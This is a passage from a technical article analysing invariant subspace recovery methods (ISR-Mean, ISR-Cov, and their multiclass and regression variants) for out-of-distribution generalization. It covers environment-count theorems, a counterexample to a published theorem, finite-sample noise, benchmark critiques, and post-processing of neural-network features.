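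datasets. The theorem assumes that means and covariances have no special pattern beyond agreeing on that subspace. Each dataset after the first adds one equation for the mean, which is linear in v, and one for the variance, which is quadratic. Each equation lowers the dimension of the set of wrong answers by one, and the subspace is identifiable once that dimension is below d_c. With d_s = 20 this gives 12 datasets, compared with 21 for ISR-Mean and two for ISR-Cov under its stricter assumptions.

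In the small example, the theorem requires three environments. Suppose there are only two, with spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 2), spurious variances 1 and 4, and a covariance between z_c and s_1 that rises from 0 to 1. Two directions, x_1 and 4x_1 − x_2 − x_3 = 3z_c − s_1 − s_2, each have the same mean and variance in both environments. The second has mean 1 and variance 11. A third environment with spurious mean (0, 0) changes the second direction's mean to 3, so only x_1 remains invariant.

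Even when the answer is identifiable, it can be hard to compute because the SSA objective can have local minima. The same paper gives an algebraic algorithm that avoids them, but with covariances alone it needs d(d + 1)/2 − d_c(d_c + 1)/2 + 1 datasets. That is 6 in the small example and 311 for d_c = 5 and d_s = 20.

Simulations in *Stationary subspace analysis based on second-order statistics* (2021) also suggest using more than the minimum number of segments. Splitting a series into only two segments always gave the worst results. Six did better, and with small samples six were better than twelve, because each segment needs enough data to estimate its statistics.

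### Combining means and covariances

A learner can also combine the two ISR procedures directly, without SSA's harder optimization. The matrix C from ISR-Mean has no negative eigenvalues. ΔΣ may have some, but its square doesn't, and the square sends the same directions to zero. So the sum

M = C + Σ_pairs (ΔΣ)²

has eigenvalue zero exactly along the directions that C and every ΔΣ send to zero. The d_c eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues then take the place of P′.

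In the earlier two-environment example with spurious variances (1, 1) and (4, 1), neither C nor ΔΣ is enough alone, but M has eigenvalues 0, 0.89 and 10.11, and its zero direction is (1, 0, 0). If the spurious covariances of any two environments differ in at most r directions, the minimum number of environments falls to ⌈d_s/(r + 1)⌉ + 1. With 20 spurious dimensions and r = 1, the minimum is 11 instead of 21.

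How the terms are weighted matters with real data, though not with unlimited data. C is in squared units of the input and (ΔΣ)² is in fourth powers, so the result would depend on whether the inputs were measured in metres or centimetres. Rescaling the inputs first, as SSA does, removes this dependence. In one setting of the 2021 simulations, methods that used only means or only correlations over time failed completely, but a method that combined both with variances still worked well.

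The drawback is that the sum relies on the assumptions of both procedures. If z_c's class mean, variance, or correlation with the spurious features changes across environments, M no longer has a zero eigenvalue in the invariant direction. A learner with enough environments for ISR-Mean alone gains nothing by also taking on ISR-Cov's assumptions.

### Choosing a procedure

What a learner should use depends first on how the spurious features differ between the training environments.

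| Spurious features differ in | Procedure | Environments needed | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | Class mean of the invariant features is stable |
| Variances only | ISR-Cov | 2, if every spurious direction changes | Invariant covariance, and its correlation with spurious features, are stable |
| Both, with more than d_s environments | ISR-Mean | d_s + 1 | As for means only |
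| Both, with d_s environments or fewer | ISR-Cov, or the combined matrix M | 2 for ISR-Cov; ⌈d_s/(r + 1)⌉ + 1 for M | All of the above |
| Neither | None | More environments of the same kind don't help | Whether a different kind of environment is available |

The third row lists ISR-Mean because it makes weaker demands on the invariant features.

 

ISR-Cov is the better choice in that row only if the class mean of the invariant features is the most likely to change, as with cattle breeds of different average size.

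When both the means and the variances change enough, running both procedures helps test their assumptions. With unlimited data and a correct model, they return the same subspace. In the example where z_c moved in the third environment, ISR-Mean returns the direction (1, 1, 1) and ISR-Cov, given unequal spurious variances, returns (1, 0, 0). These directions are 55 degrees apart, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

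Agreement between the two procedures is weaker evidence, because they can agree and both be wrong. For the fifty countries that differ only in their share of grass photographs, both miss the same nineteen spurious directions.

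## More than two classes, and continuous targets

ISR-Mean can ignore the negative class because the linear Gaussian model makes the two class means negatives of each other. The negative-class mean moves between environments along the same line as the positive-class mean, so using it rules out no further directions.

Real classes need not mirror each other. Suppose that cow photographs from two countries differ in how green the grass is, and camel photographs in how red the sand is. The same pair of countries then reveals two spurious directions, one from each class. *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification* (Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao, 2022) uses this idea to extend ISR-Mean to k classes. *Efficient invariant feature subspace recovery for domain generalization* (Balasubramaniam, 2023) adds a version for continuous targets. Both extensions are part of the 2023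 paper by Wang and colleagues.

### ISR-Multiclass

The model drops the mirror symmetry and gives each class its own means. For class y in environment e,

z_c ~ N(μ_y, σ_c² I) and z_s ~ N(μ_ye, σ_e² I),

and the mixing is x = A z_c + B z_s as before. The mean input of the class is therefore A μ_y + B μ_ye. The procedure has five steps:

1. Average the inputs of each class in each environment, which gives kE class means.
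2. For each class separately, subtract the average of its E means, compute the covariance matrix of the centred means, and keep the E − 1 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Put the eigenvectors from all the classes side by side, as the columns of one d × (E − 1)k matrix.
4. Take the *singular value decomposition* of this matrix. It gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the columns extend in that direction. Select the d_s directions with the largest singular values.
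5. Project all inputs onto the directions perpendicular to these, and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

The centring in step 2 has to happen within each class. The classifier depends on the differences between μ_1, μ_2 and so on, and centring all the class means together would mark those differences for removal.

Step 5 applies the same projection to every input because the class of a new photograph is unknown. A separate projection for each class would keep more information, since a feature can be unstable for cows and stable for camels.

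After centring, E means have at most E − 1 independent directions, so k classes supply at most (E − 1)k. Covering d_s spurious dimensions requires (E − 1)k ≥ d_s, or

E = ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1.

For ten spurious dimensions this gives the following numbers.

| Classes (k) | Directions per added environment | Environments for ISR-Multiclass | Environments for ISR-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 11 |
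| 10 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

More than ten classes wouldn't lower the number any further, because a single environment leaves nothing to compare.

### The stated assumption is too weak

Wang and colleagues claim in Theorem 3 that ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments are *sufficient* if the raw spurious means μ_ye, taken over all classes and environments, span as many dimensions as possible, min(Ek, d_s). But this assumption doesn't guarantee recovery.

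Suppose there are two classes, two environments and two spurious features. Class 1 has spurious means (1, 0) and (2, 0) in the two environments, and class 2 has (0, 1) and (1, 1). The raw means span the plane, so the assumption holds, and the formula gives E = 2. But both classes' means change by (1, 0) between environments, so nothing shows that s_2 is spurious.

With the mixing from the small example, x = (z_c, z_c + s_1, s_2), the matrix in step 3 has two columns, both equal to (0, 1, 0) up to sign. Its singular values are √2 and 0. Step 4 still requires two directions, so the second is an arbitrary direction perpendicular to (0, 1, 0). If it is (0, 0, 1), the learner keeps the invariant feature, x_1 = z_c, but if it is (1, 0, 0), the learner discards that feature and keeps s_2. With balanced classes and variances of 1, a classifier on s_2 is 69.1% accurate in training and 30.9% accurate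 in a new environment where the two classes swap their means of s_2.

A learner who notices the zero singular value can remove only (0, 1, 0), but then s_2 remains alongside z_c. If z_c has mean 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 2, the resulting classifier is 86.8% accurate in training, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor, but its accuracy falls to 74.9% after the swap.

The original binary model is another counterexample. In the first two environments of the small example, the positive class has spurious means (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the negative class has (−2, 0) and (0, −2). These four points span the plane too, so Theorem 3 would allow recovery with two environments. But within each class, the difference between environments lies along (1, −1), so s_1 + s_2 survives, as it does with ISR-Mean. Wang and colleagues know that mirrored means require d_s + 1 environments, but their assumption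 doesn't exclude this case.

The proof in their Appendix A.3 contains a mistake. It shows that the stacked matrix has rank *at most* (E − 1)k, so the rank can reach d_s only if E ≥ d_s/k + 1. This method therefore needs at least ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments. The proof then describes the rank under the assumption as "capped at" d_s and concludes that d_s singular values are positive, but an upper bound on the rank can't establish that. The raw means are also the wrong quantities to examine, because the centring in step 2 leaves only their differences.

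The stacked directions determine the invariant subspace if the within-class differences μ_ye − μ_ye′, taken over all classes y and all pairs of environments e and e′, span all d_s spurious dimensions. A vector v is perpendicular to every stacked direction exactly when Bᵀv is perpendicular to every one of these differences. If the differences span the spurious space, then Bᵀv = 0, so the directions that remain are the null space of Bᵀ, which is the invariant subspace. If they don't, some spurious direction remains. In the counterexample, changing the means of class 2 to (0, 1) and (0, 2) would meet the condition.

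If the class means have no particular pattern, the condition almost always holds at the minimum number of environments. The counterexample is realistic, though, because an environment can shift every class in the same way. For example, a hospital's scanner might brighten all its patients' images regardless of diagnosis. Every class then supplies the same E − 1 directions, and the requirement is still d_s + 1 environments even with a thousand classes. Having more classes reduces this requirement only to the extent that environments affect classes differently.

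Step 2 also causes a problem when there are many environments, because it always selects E − 1 eigenvectors per class, even when fewer eigenvalues are positive. Take two classes, ten environments, and five dimensions each of invariant and spurious features. Each class then contributes nine directions, but only five can come from spurious changes. The other four are arbitrary directions in the invariant space, which the learner should keep. Two four-dimensional subspaces of a five-dimensional space share at least three dimensions, and these get the same singular value, √2, as the spurious ones. Selecting only eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, as Wang and colleagues' accompanying text implies, fixes this. A simpler fix is to add up the k covariance matrices from step 2 and keep the d_c eigenvectors of the sum with the smallest eigenvalues, which also gives small, noisy changes less weight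 than large ones.

### Tests with several classes

Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Multiclass on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, two to seven classes, and 10,000 examples per environment. They made the spurious features ten times as large as the invariant ones, mixed them together with a random orthogonal matrix, and randomized the spurious features in the test data. With k classes, ISR-Multiclass matched an oracle (a model trained on the randomized test distribution) at roughly ⌈5/k⌉ + 1 environments, for example three with three classes and two with five or more. ISR-Mean, applied to one class, and ERM both had higher errors when there were many classes and few environments.

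This agrees with the formula, but the test can't reveal the gap in the theorem because the spurious means were drawn independently from a uniform distribution for each class and environment. Their within-class differences therefore span the spurious space with probability one whenever (E − 1)k ≥ 5.

The second test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits mostly appears in its own colour during training and in random colours during testing. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks in four ways, then applied ISR-Multiclass at the last layer with the colours as environments. Two of these training methods add an information bottleneck (IB), a penalty on the variance of the network's features. The 100 combinations of digit and colour form the groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The table gives averages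 over five runs, before and after ISR-Multiclass.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group | Average of the ten worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 21.9% | 2.4% → 39.6% |
| IB-ERM | 70.6% → 81.4% | 0.9% → 27.4% | 10.1% → 42.6% |
| IRM | 73.9% → 82.0% | 8.3% → 34.3% | 25.7% → 45.4% |
| IB-IRM | 77.8% → 83.0% | 9.7% → 32.3% | 32.1% → 49.2% |

The gains are large, and largest for the networks that relied most on colour. The worst-group figures are noisy because each group has only about 300 images. For ERM after processing, the standard deviation is 13.4 points. All four networks remain far below the oracle's 99.0%.

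The experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of having ten classes, though. The environment is the colour, so moving from the red environment to the green one changes every digit in much the same way. If the network represents colour independently of the digit, ten colours give at most nine directions, whether the learner uses one class or all ten. The other classes might still help by averaging out noise, especially for digits that seldom appear in a given colour.

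### ISR-Regression

With a continuous target, such as an angle or an exam score, there are no classes to average over. Wang and colleagues handle this by changing the causal model. In the classification model the label produces the features. In their regression model the invariant features determine the target, and they also influence the spurious features:

- z_c ~ N(μ_c, σ_c² I), the same in every environment
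- y = w_c · z_c + b_c, also the same in every environment
- z_s = W_e z_c + b_e, where the matrix W_e and the vector b_e depend on the environment
- x = A z_c + B z_s

The spurious features correlate with y because both depend on z_c, and the correlation changes with W_e.

In environment e, z_s has mean μ_e = W_e μ_c + b_e, so the mean of all inputs is A μ_c + B μ_e, the same expression as the positive-class mean in ISR-Mean. The procedure is therefore ISR-Mean without the class. It averages all inputs in each environment, runs PCA on the E averages, removes the d_s directions in which they vary most, and fits a linear regression to what remains. The same proof applies, and it still requires d_s + 1 environments whose spurious means don't all lie in an affine subspace of dimension less than d_s.

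Finding the subspace does not use the target, so unlabelled inputs from additional environments would work just as well for this step. Ignoring the target is also a serious restriction, because the mean of z_c must then be the same in every environment, whereas ISR-Mean needs this only within a class.

Suppose the input x = (z_c, z_s) has one invariant feature z_c and one spurious feature z_s, and the target is y = z_c. In the first environment z_c has mean 1 and z_s = z_c, and in the second z_c has mean 2 and z_s = 2z_c. The average inputs are (1, 1) and (2, 4). ISR-Regression removes their difference, the direction (1, 3), and keeps 3z_c − z_s, whose mean is 2 in both environments. If z_c has variance 1, the regression gives this feature a positive weight. In a new environment with z_s = 4z_c, the feature equals −z_c, so the predictions fall as the true target rises.

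Ordinary least squares would have solved this example. A linear predictor a z_c + c z_s has to satisfy a + c = 1 in the first environment and a + 2c = 1 in the second, so a = 1 and c = 0. Least squares also works beyond this example because, in the regression model, z_s adds no information about y once z_c is known, and the input determines z_c exactly. The best predictor from all the inputs is therefore the optimal invariant predictor, and ERM on pooled data finds it as long as W_e differs enough between environments. If d_s ≤ d_c, as Wang and colleagues assume, two environments are generally enough. Noise in y doesn't change this if it is independent of the features.

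In its own model, with unlimited data, ISR-Regression needs more environments than the baseline it is supposed to improve on. In the classification model, by contrast, z_s adds information about the label, which is why ERM fails there. ISR-Regression could still be useful where the model is wrong, for instance if the inputs reveal z_c only imperfectly and the spurious features supply the missing information, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

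### Tests with continuous targets

Wang and colleagues' synthetic test follows the regression model, with five invariant dimensions (d_c), three to six spurious ones (d_s) and 10,000 examples per environment. ISR-Regression matched the oracle from about d_s + 1 environments on, though when d_s was at least as large as d_c, it did not always match at exactly d_s + 1. With fewer than d_s environments, it still had lower errors than ERM and IRMv1, and IRMv1 did worse than ERM.

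ERM's poor performance here is surprising at first, because the target has no noise and an exact least-squares fit should recover the invariant predictor from two environments. The cause is probably how the models were trained. Wang and colleagues multiplied the spurious features by 50, which they say makes the invariant features harder to learn under regularization, and they fitted the models with Adam, an iterative optimizer. If so, the comparison tests how well each method handles badly scaled inputs, and an exact solver would be a fairer baseline.

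The task in the next test, Rotated Colored Fashion MNIST, is to predict the angle by which a picture of a garment has been rotated. Pictures with larger angles are redder in the training data, but colour and angle are unrelated in the test data. Wang and colleagues formed environments by grouping the training pictures by their average red value, and applied ISR-Regression to the 512 features of a fine-tuned ResNet-18, a standard image network. Two of the baselines, MixUp and C-MixUp, blend pairs of training examples, and C-MixUp is more likely to choose pairs with similar targets. The errors below are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

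| Training method | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.262 → 0.247 | 0.291 → 0.270 |
| MixUp | 0.250 → 0.245 | 0.268 → 0.263 |
| C-MixUp | 0.260 → 0.248 | 0.293 → 0.271 |
| IRM | 0.255 → 0.255 | 0.277 → 0.273 |
| Oracle | 0.112 | 0.164 |

ISR-Regression closes about a tenth of the gap between ERM and the oracle on average. Gains were similar on the last dataset, Law School, where the task is to predict students' undergraduate grades and the environment is gender. Wang and colleagues resampled the training set so that high grades were more common for one gender. ISR-Regression raised the share of variance explained by an ERM network from 0.224 to 0.239 overall, and from 0.163 to 0.193 for the worse-off gender. The oracle reached 0.321 and 0.299. ISR-Regression also improved networks trained with reweighted groups or with GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst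 group, but the improvement for the reweighted networks was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Both datasets violate the model in the same way, by design. If y = w_c · z_c + b_c and z_c has the same mean in every environment, the average target must also be the same in every environment. But in the garment pictures the redder environments have larger average angles, and in the Law School data one gender has higher average grades. The environment averages therefore differ along directions that do predict the target, and ISR-Regression will treat part of that signal as spurious. This may be one reason the gains are small.

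Anyone with labelled data can check for this problem by comparing the average target across environments before running the procedure. If the averages differ, a natural fix is to compare environments only among examples with similar targets, as ISR-Mean does within a class. This would work when the environments differ in how common each target value is, but the invariant features have the same distribution at any given value. Resampling by grade and gender produces roughly this kind of difference.

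## Finite data: setting the dimension and reading the synthetic tests

Both theorems assume unlimited data, and both procedures take d_c as an input. In practice a learner has only a limited sample, so its class means and covariances are slightly wrong, and it usually has to use the same sample to decide how many directions to keep.

### What sampling noise does to the subspace

Wang and colleagues use the flag-mean version of ISR-Cov because noise can hide a small difference between spurious variances. They don't give a formula for how large the difference must be to be detected, but one follows from the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on the eigenvectors of noisy matrices.

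Suppose the learner computes ΔΣ + H instead of ΔΣ, where H is the sampling error. Let ‖H‖ be the largest eigenvalue of H in absolute value, δ the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of ΔΣ in absolute value, and θ the largest angle between the true invariant subspace and the estimated one. If ‖H‖ is less than half of δ, then

sin θ ≤ ‖H‖ / (δ − ‖H‖).

The error in the subspace is at most the noise divided by the difference between the smallest real signal and the noise.

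1. Adding H moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖H‖. The d_c eigenvalues that should be zero therefore stay within ‖H‖ of zero, and all the others stay at least δ − ‖H‖ away from it, so ISR-Cov keeps the right group.
2. Take a vector u of length 1 in the true invariant subspace. Since ΔΣ u = 0, the noisy matrix sends u to Hu.
3. Let q be an eigenvector that the procedure discards, with eigenvalue λ. Then λ(q · u) = q · Hu. Every discarded λ is at least δ − ‖H‖ in size, so the discarded part of u has length at most ‖H‖/(δ − ‖H‖). For the worst u, that length is sin θ.

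The number of environments doesn't appear in the bound. Two environments are enough for ISR-Cov only if δ is large compared with the noise.

### Standard deviations that are too close

In this example, the input has ten dimensions, five invariant and five spurious, with no mixing. Each environment has 5,000 positive examples, and every feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its variance is about 0.01.

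The estimated covariance between two unrelated features has a standard error of σ²/√n, which is 0.00014 here. Subtracting two such estimates raises this to 0.0002. A symmetric d × d matrix of errors like these has a largest eigenvalue of roughly

‖H‖ ≈ 2σ²√(2d/n),

or 0.0013. (In a matrix as small as 10 × 10 the typical value is slightly lower, about 0.0012.)

If the spurious standard deviation is 0.10 in one environment and 0.12 in the other, the variances differ by 0.0144 − 0.0100 = 0.0044, more than three times the noise. In a typical sample, five eigenvalues lie within 0.0007 of zero and the other five between 0.0035 and 0.0053, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. If the standard deviations are 0.100 and 0.101, the variances differ by only 0.0002, a sixth of the noise. All ten eigenvalues then scatter around zero, and the five that ISR-Cov keeps are close to a random choice. Noise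 shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making this difference as clear as the first would take about two million positive examples per environment.

The noise also grows with input dimension. With 500 dimensions instead of ten, it is seven times as large, about 0.009, and even 0.10 and 0.12 can no longer be told apart.

The recovered subspace can also be inaccurate even when the difference is detected. For 0.10 against 0.12, the Davis–Kahan bound allows an angle of up to 25 degrees. The typical angle is closer to 10 degrees, because only the errors that link invariant features to spurious ones tilt the subspace. Each recovered invariant feature then contains about 0.05 of each spurious feature. This is harmless if all features have similar means. But if the invariant features have a class mean of 0.1 and the spurious ones have means around 1, the contamination shifts a recovered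 feature by about 0.11, more than its own class mean, and ERM will use it. So the tilt has to be small relative to the ratio of invariant to spurious signal, which a learner can't observe directly.

### Means that nearly fail to span

For ISR-Mean, the class means themselves are easier to examine. With the same 5,000 examples and σ = 0.1, each coordinate of a class mean has a standard error of σ/√n = 0.0014.

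Five spurious dimensions require six environments. Suppose five of the six spurious means lie in a four-dimensional hyperplane and the sixth lies at a distance h from it. With unlimited data, any positive h is enough. With 5,000 examples, the errors in the five invariant coordinates add up to a displacement of about 0.0035, and the recovered spurious direction tilts towards the invariant features by an angle whose tangent is 0.0035/h.

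| Distance h of the sixth mean | Typical tilt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 degrees | The direction is almost exactly right |
| 0.01 | 19 degrees | The kept features contain a good deal of the spurious one |
| 0.001 | 74 degrees | ISR-Mean mostly discards an invariant direction and keeps the spurious one |

The same mechanism gives a practical reason to focus on the smallest eigenvalue of the spurious means, as Zhou and colleagues do, instead of on the number of environments. Six environments can satisfy Theorem 1 and still be useless at any realistic sample size.

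A learner can't detect this failure from the eigenvalues of C unless there are more than d_s + 1 environments. C is computed from only E class means, so it has at most E − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, however noisy the means are. With ten dimensions and six environments, five eigenvalues are exactly zero in every sample, including the one with the 74-degree tilt. With more environments, sampling noise usually turns zero eigenvalues into small nonzero ones, and a learner can compare their size with the others.

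### Choosing the number of directions to keep

Wang and colleagues expect a "phase transition" in the eigenvalues, with d_c zeros followed by a jump. In a finite sample the learner looks for a group of small eigenvalues and a gap. Where the gap is not obvious, shuffling the data gives an estimate of the noise:

1. From each positive example, subtract the mean of its own environment.
2. Deal these centred examples out to the environments at random, keeping the original sample sizes.
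3. Recompute ΔΣ (or C, for ISR-Mean) and note its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and take the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed.

Eigenvalues of the real matrix above that threshold are evidence of spurious directions, and the learner keeps the remaining directions. This is a general statistical method and not part of ISR. It counts only the spurious directions detectable in this sample, so it tends to keep too many directions.

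Keeping too many directions is the more dangerous mistake. In the small example with three environments, setting d_c to 2 instead of 1 makes ISR-Mean keep both x_1 and x_2 + x_3, the direction with eigenvalue 4/9. ERM with squared loss on these two features gives exactly the classifier it finds on the raw inputs, so one extra direction removes all the benefit of ISR-Mean here.

Keeping too few directions lowers accuracy but does not add spurious features to the classifier. Suppose there are five invariant features, each with class mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. The best classifier on all five has an error of 1.3%. With four directions the error is typically a little over 2%, and with one it is around 16%, though this varies a lot because sampling noise determines which direction is kept. The drop in accuracy is the same in every environment, so it is visible in the training data.

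Ordinary validation can't determine how many directions to keep. A validation set drawn from the training environments contains the same spurious correlations, so in the small example two directions score higher (89.7% accuracy) than one (84.1%). Holding out a whole environment is better, but with exactly d_s + 1 environments this leaves only d_s for training, one too few for ISR-Mean. It also fails to detect any spurious direction that the held-out environment shares with the others. Someone who cares about the worst case should lean towards keeping fewer directions. For neural-network features, d_s is unknown, so Wang and colleagues tune it as a hyperparameter when they use ISR-Cov.

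### The Linear Unit-Tests

The main synthetic evidence for both procedures comes from a benchmark with ten input dimensions. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, proposed three small problems, plus a "scrambled" version of each in which a random rotation mixes the features. Arjovsky is one of the researchers behind it, as he is behind IRM. Example 1 is a regression problem, and Wang and colleagues leave it out. The others, with five invariant and five spurious features, are these:

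- *Example 2*, the benchmark mentioned earlier in which label frequencies vary, imitates cows and camels. All five invariant features have class means of +1 or −1 times a small scale, and all five spurious features have means of +1 on grass and −1 on sand. In the first three environments, 95%, 97% and 99% of cows are on grass.
- *Example 3* follows the linear Gaussian model. The invariant features have class means of ±0.1, and each environment draws its five spurious means from a standard normal distribution, so they are typically about ten times as large. All variances are equal.
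- *Example 3′* is Wang and colleagues' variant with unequal spurious variances, which ISR-Cov needs.

The scrambled versions are 2s, 3s and 3s′. Each environment has 10,000 examples, and about half are positive in Examples 3 and 3′. Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across the test examples, and the oracle again trains on data like the test data.

Aubin and colleagues give 0.1 as the variance of the noise in Example 3, but Wang and colleagues' main text gives it as the standard deviation. The best invariant classifier would have an error of 24% if 0.1 is the variance and 1.3% if it is the standard deviation. Aubin and colleagues report an oracle error of 0.00, which is far closer to 1.3%, although 1.3% should round to 0.01.

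With three environments, none of the existing methods came close to the oracle on these problems. The table averages Aubin and colleagues' test errors over the three environments. IGA, the method in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020), penalizes differences between the environments' loss gradients. AND-mask updates the model only in directions where most environments' gradients have the same sign.

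| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Example 2s | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Example 3 | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Example 3s | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

Under the recipe for Example 2, a classifier that uses only the background and labels everything on grass a cow would have errors of 43%, 50% and 42% in the three shuffled test environments. Aubin and colleagues report exactly these errors for IRMv1 and IGA on Example 2, and for every method except the oracle on Example 2s, so IRMv1 had apparently learned nothing about the animals.

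Both groups then varied the number of environments from 2 to 10 and repeated each run 50 times. Wang and colleagues took the baseline results for Examples 2 and 3 from Aubin and colleagues and ran the baselines themselves on Example 3′. They report the results as curves and describe them in the text.

| Problem | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples 2, 2s | Matches the oracle with few environments | Matches the oracle from E = 2 | IRMv1 does worse than ERM; IGA improves with more environments, but only on the unscrambled version |
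| Examples 3, 3s | Matches the oracle from E = 6 | No variance differences to use | IRMv1 approaches the oracle at about E = 6 |
| Examples 3′, 3s′ | Much as on Example 3 | Matches the oracle from E = 2 | Much as on Example 3 |

For ISR-Mean, Example 3 agrees with the theorem, since d_s + 1 = 6. But it is a weak test of the effect of noise, because with ten environments the signal eigenvalues of C are typically 0.1 or more and the noise eigenvalues are a few millionths. No test varies the number of examples.

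Wang and colleagues also write that "ISRs", in the plural, match the oracle on Example 3 when E exceeds 5. This would be hard to explain for ISR-Cov, because the class covariances in Example 3 are the same in every environment. Their conclusion claims a match for ISR-Cov only on Examples 2 and 3′ and the scrambled versions, which is the safer reading.

Example 3′ is the fairest test of ISR-Cov, and ISR-Cov does well on it, though it probably fails in a few runs at E = 2. Two standard deviations drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.3 are within 0.01 of each other about 10% of the time, or in roughly five of the 50 runs. With a gap that small, each recovered feature typically contains about 0.1 of each spurious feature, enough to swamp the invariant signal. Five failed runs would raise the average error by at most about five points, so the average can still look close to the oracle's.

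The comparison with IRMv1 favours ISR. Both studies try 20 random hyperparameter settings per method and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data that still contain the spurious correlations. This rule pushes IRMv1 toward a weak invariance penalty, because a strong one raises the validation error. ISR has no penalty weight to tune, and its algorithm takes the true d_c as an input, which the baselines never receive.

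Others have raised doubts about the baselines. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo, in *Enhancing Unit-tests for Invariance Discovery*, found that better hyperparameter tuning alone lets established algorithms solve one of Aubin and colleagues' problems. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, found that IRMv1 has problems with scaling and can be unstable under small changes to the optimal regressor, sometimes performing worse than ERM. The large gaps between ISR and IRMv1 on Example 2 therefore partly reflect how hard IRMv1 is to train and tune.

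### Why both procedures pass Example 2

On Example 2, both ISR procedures succeed although the data violate the conditions of both theorems. Within each class, the environments differ only in the share of animals on grass, as with the fifty countries, so the spurious class means lie on one line and the class covariances differ by a matrix of rank one. Each procedure therefore detects only one of the five spurious directions, the average of the background features, which all flip sign together.

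Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. The explanation that follows is an inference from the recipe, not a result they report.

The other four spurious directions are differences among the background features, such as the first minus the second. Such a difference has mean zero and the same variance on both grass and sand, so it is noise and does not help classification. In effect, Example 2 has one harmful spurious dimension, and two environments are enough to find it from either the means or the covariances.

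That leaves nine directions with an exact eigenvalue of zero, five for the animal and four for background noise, and the procedures keep only five of them. Sampling noise decides which. Wang and colleagues multiply the animal features by 0.02 (Aubin and colleagues by 0.01), and the sampling error in a covariance shrinks with the square of the scale. For ISR-Cov with the first two environments, which contain about 3,000 and 5,000 cows, the eigenvalues of ΔΣ should look like this:

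| Directions | Number | With unlimited data | Typical size in a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the background features | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Differences among background features | 4 | 0 | a few thousandths |
| Animal features | 5 | 0 | a few millionths |

ISR-Cov keeps the five smallest eigenvalues, which correspond to the animal features. A rotation doesn't change eigenvalues, so the scrambled version gives the same result. The explanation holds for ISR-Cov at every E ≥ 2.

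For ISR-Mean it holds only when E is at least 6. With fewer environments, C has at least six eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and sampling noise can't break the tie. But whichever five directions the solver returns, they must include about E − 1 dimensions of animal features. With three environments that is two dimensions, which are usually plenty because the classes are more than seven standard deviations from the midpoint between them. With two environments it is one dimension, which may be only weakly related to the label, so ISR-Mean could do worse than the oracle. Wang and colleagues claim only that a small E is enough for ISR-Mean on this problem.

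The small scale of the animal features is helpful but not essential. If the animal features had the same scale as the background, ISR-Cov would keep five roughly random directions out of nine. These would contain on average five-ninths of the squared distance between the classes, which is still enough to separate the classes by about five standard deviations on each side.

Multiplying the animal features by 1,000 would change only their units, but it would make their sampling noise larger than the real change in the background. ISR-Cov would then discard most of the animal features as unstable. It would keep the four noise directions and, as its fifth direction, either one animal direction or the background average itself. Rescaling the inputs first with the whole class covariance matrix, much as stationary subspace analysis does, would remove this dependence on units.

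## Using the procedures on neural-network features

The linear model doesn't fit raw pixels, so neither procedure is much use on photographs directly. Wang and colleagues instead apply ISR to the features in a trained neural network's last hidden layer. A linear method suits these features because the network's output layer is itself a linear classifier on them. Only this classifier changes, and the network's other weights stay fixed. Si's (2021) senior thesis from the same project, *ISR*, had already presented the method as post-processing.

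### The recipe

1. Train a network on the pooled data, by ERM or any other method.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the last hidden layer. For ResNet-50, the image network in these experiments, that gives 2,048 numbers per picture.
3. Reduce these features by ordinary PCA, keeping the directions with the most variance. The reduced features take the place of the input x.
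4. Estimate the spurious directions from one class. These are the d_s eigenvectors of C (for ISR-Mean) or ΔΣ (for ISR-Cov) whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero. Stack them as the columns of a matrix Q.
5. Shrink the features along those directions by a factor s between 0 and 1: x′ = x − (1 − s) Q Qᵀ x.
6. Fit a logistic regression to x′, or keep the network's original linear classifier and apply it to x′.

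With only two environments, step 4 is simple for ISR-Mean because C has a single nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points from one class mean to the other. For photographs of waterbirds, the procedure averages the features of waterbirds on water, does the same for waterbirds on land, and shrinks the features along the difference between the two averages. ISR-Cov has only one pair of environments to compare, so there is nothing to average with the flag mean.

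The 2023 version gives settings for two of its experiments. For the Law School data, Wang and colleagues reduced 30 network features to 10 by PCA and then set s to 0. For the rotated garments, they used validation performance to choose both the number of spurious directions and the amount of shrinking.

### Shrinking is not the same as deleting

Wang and colleagues introduced step 5 to avoid numerical instability. They call it equivalent to the original algorithm, but that is true only if s = 0. For any other value of s, the effect depends on step 6.

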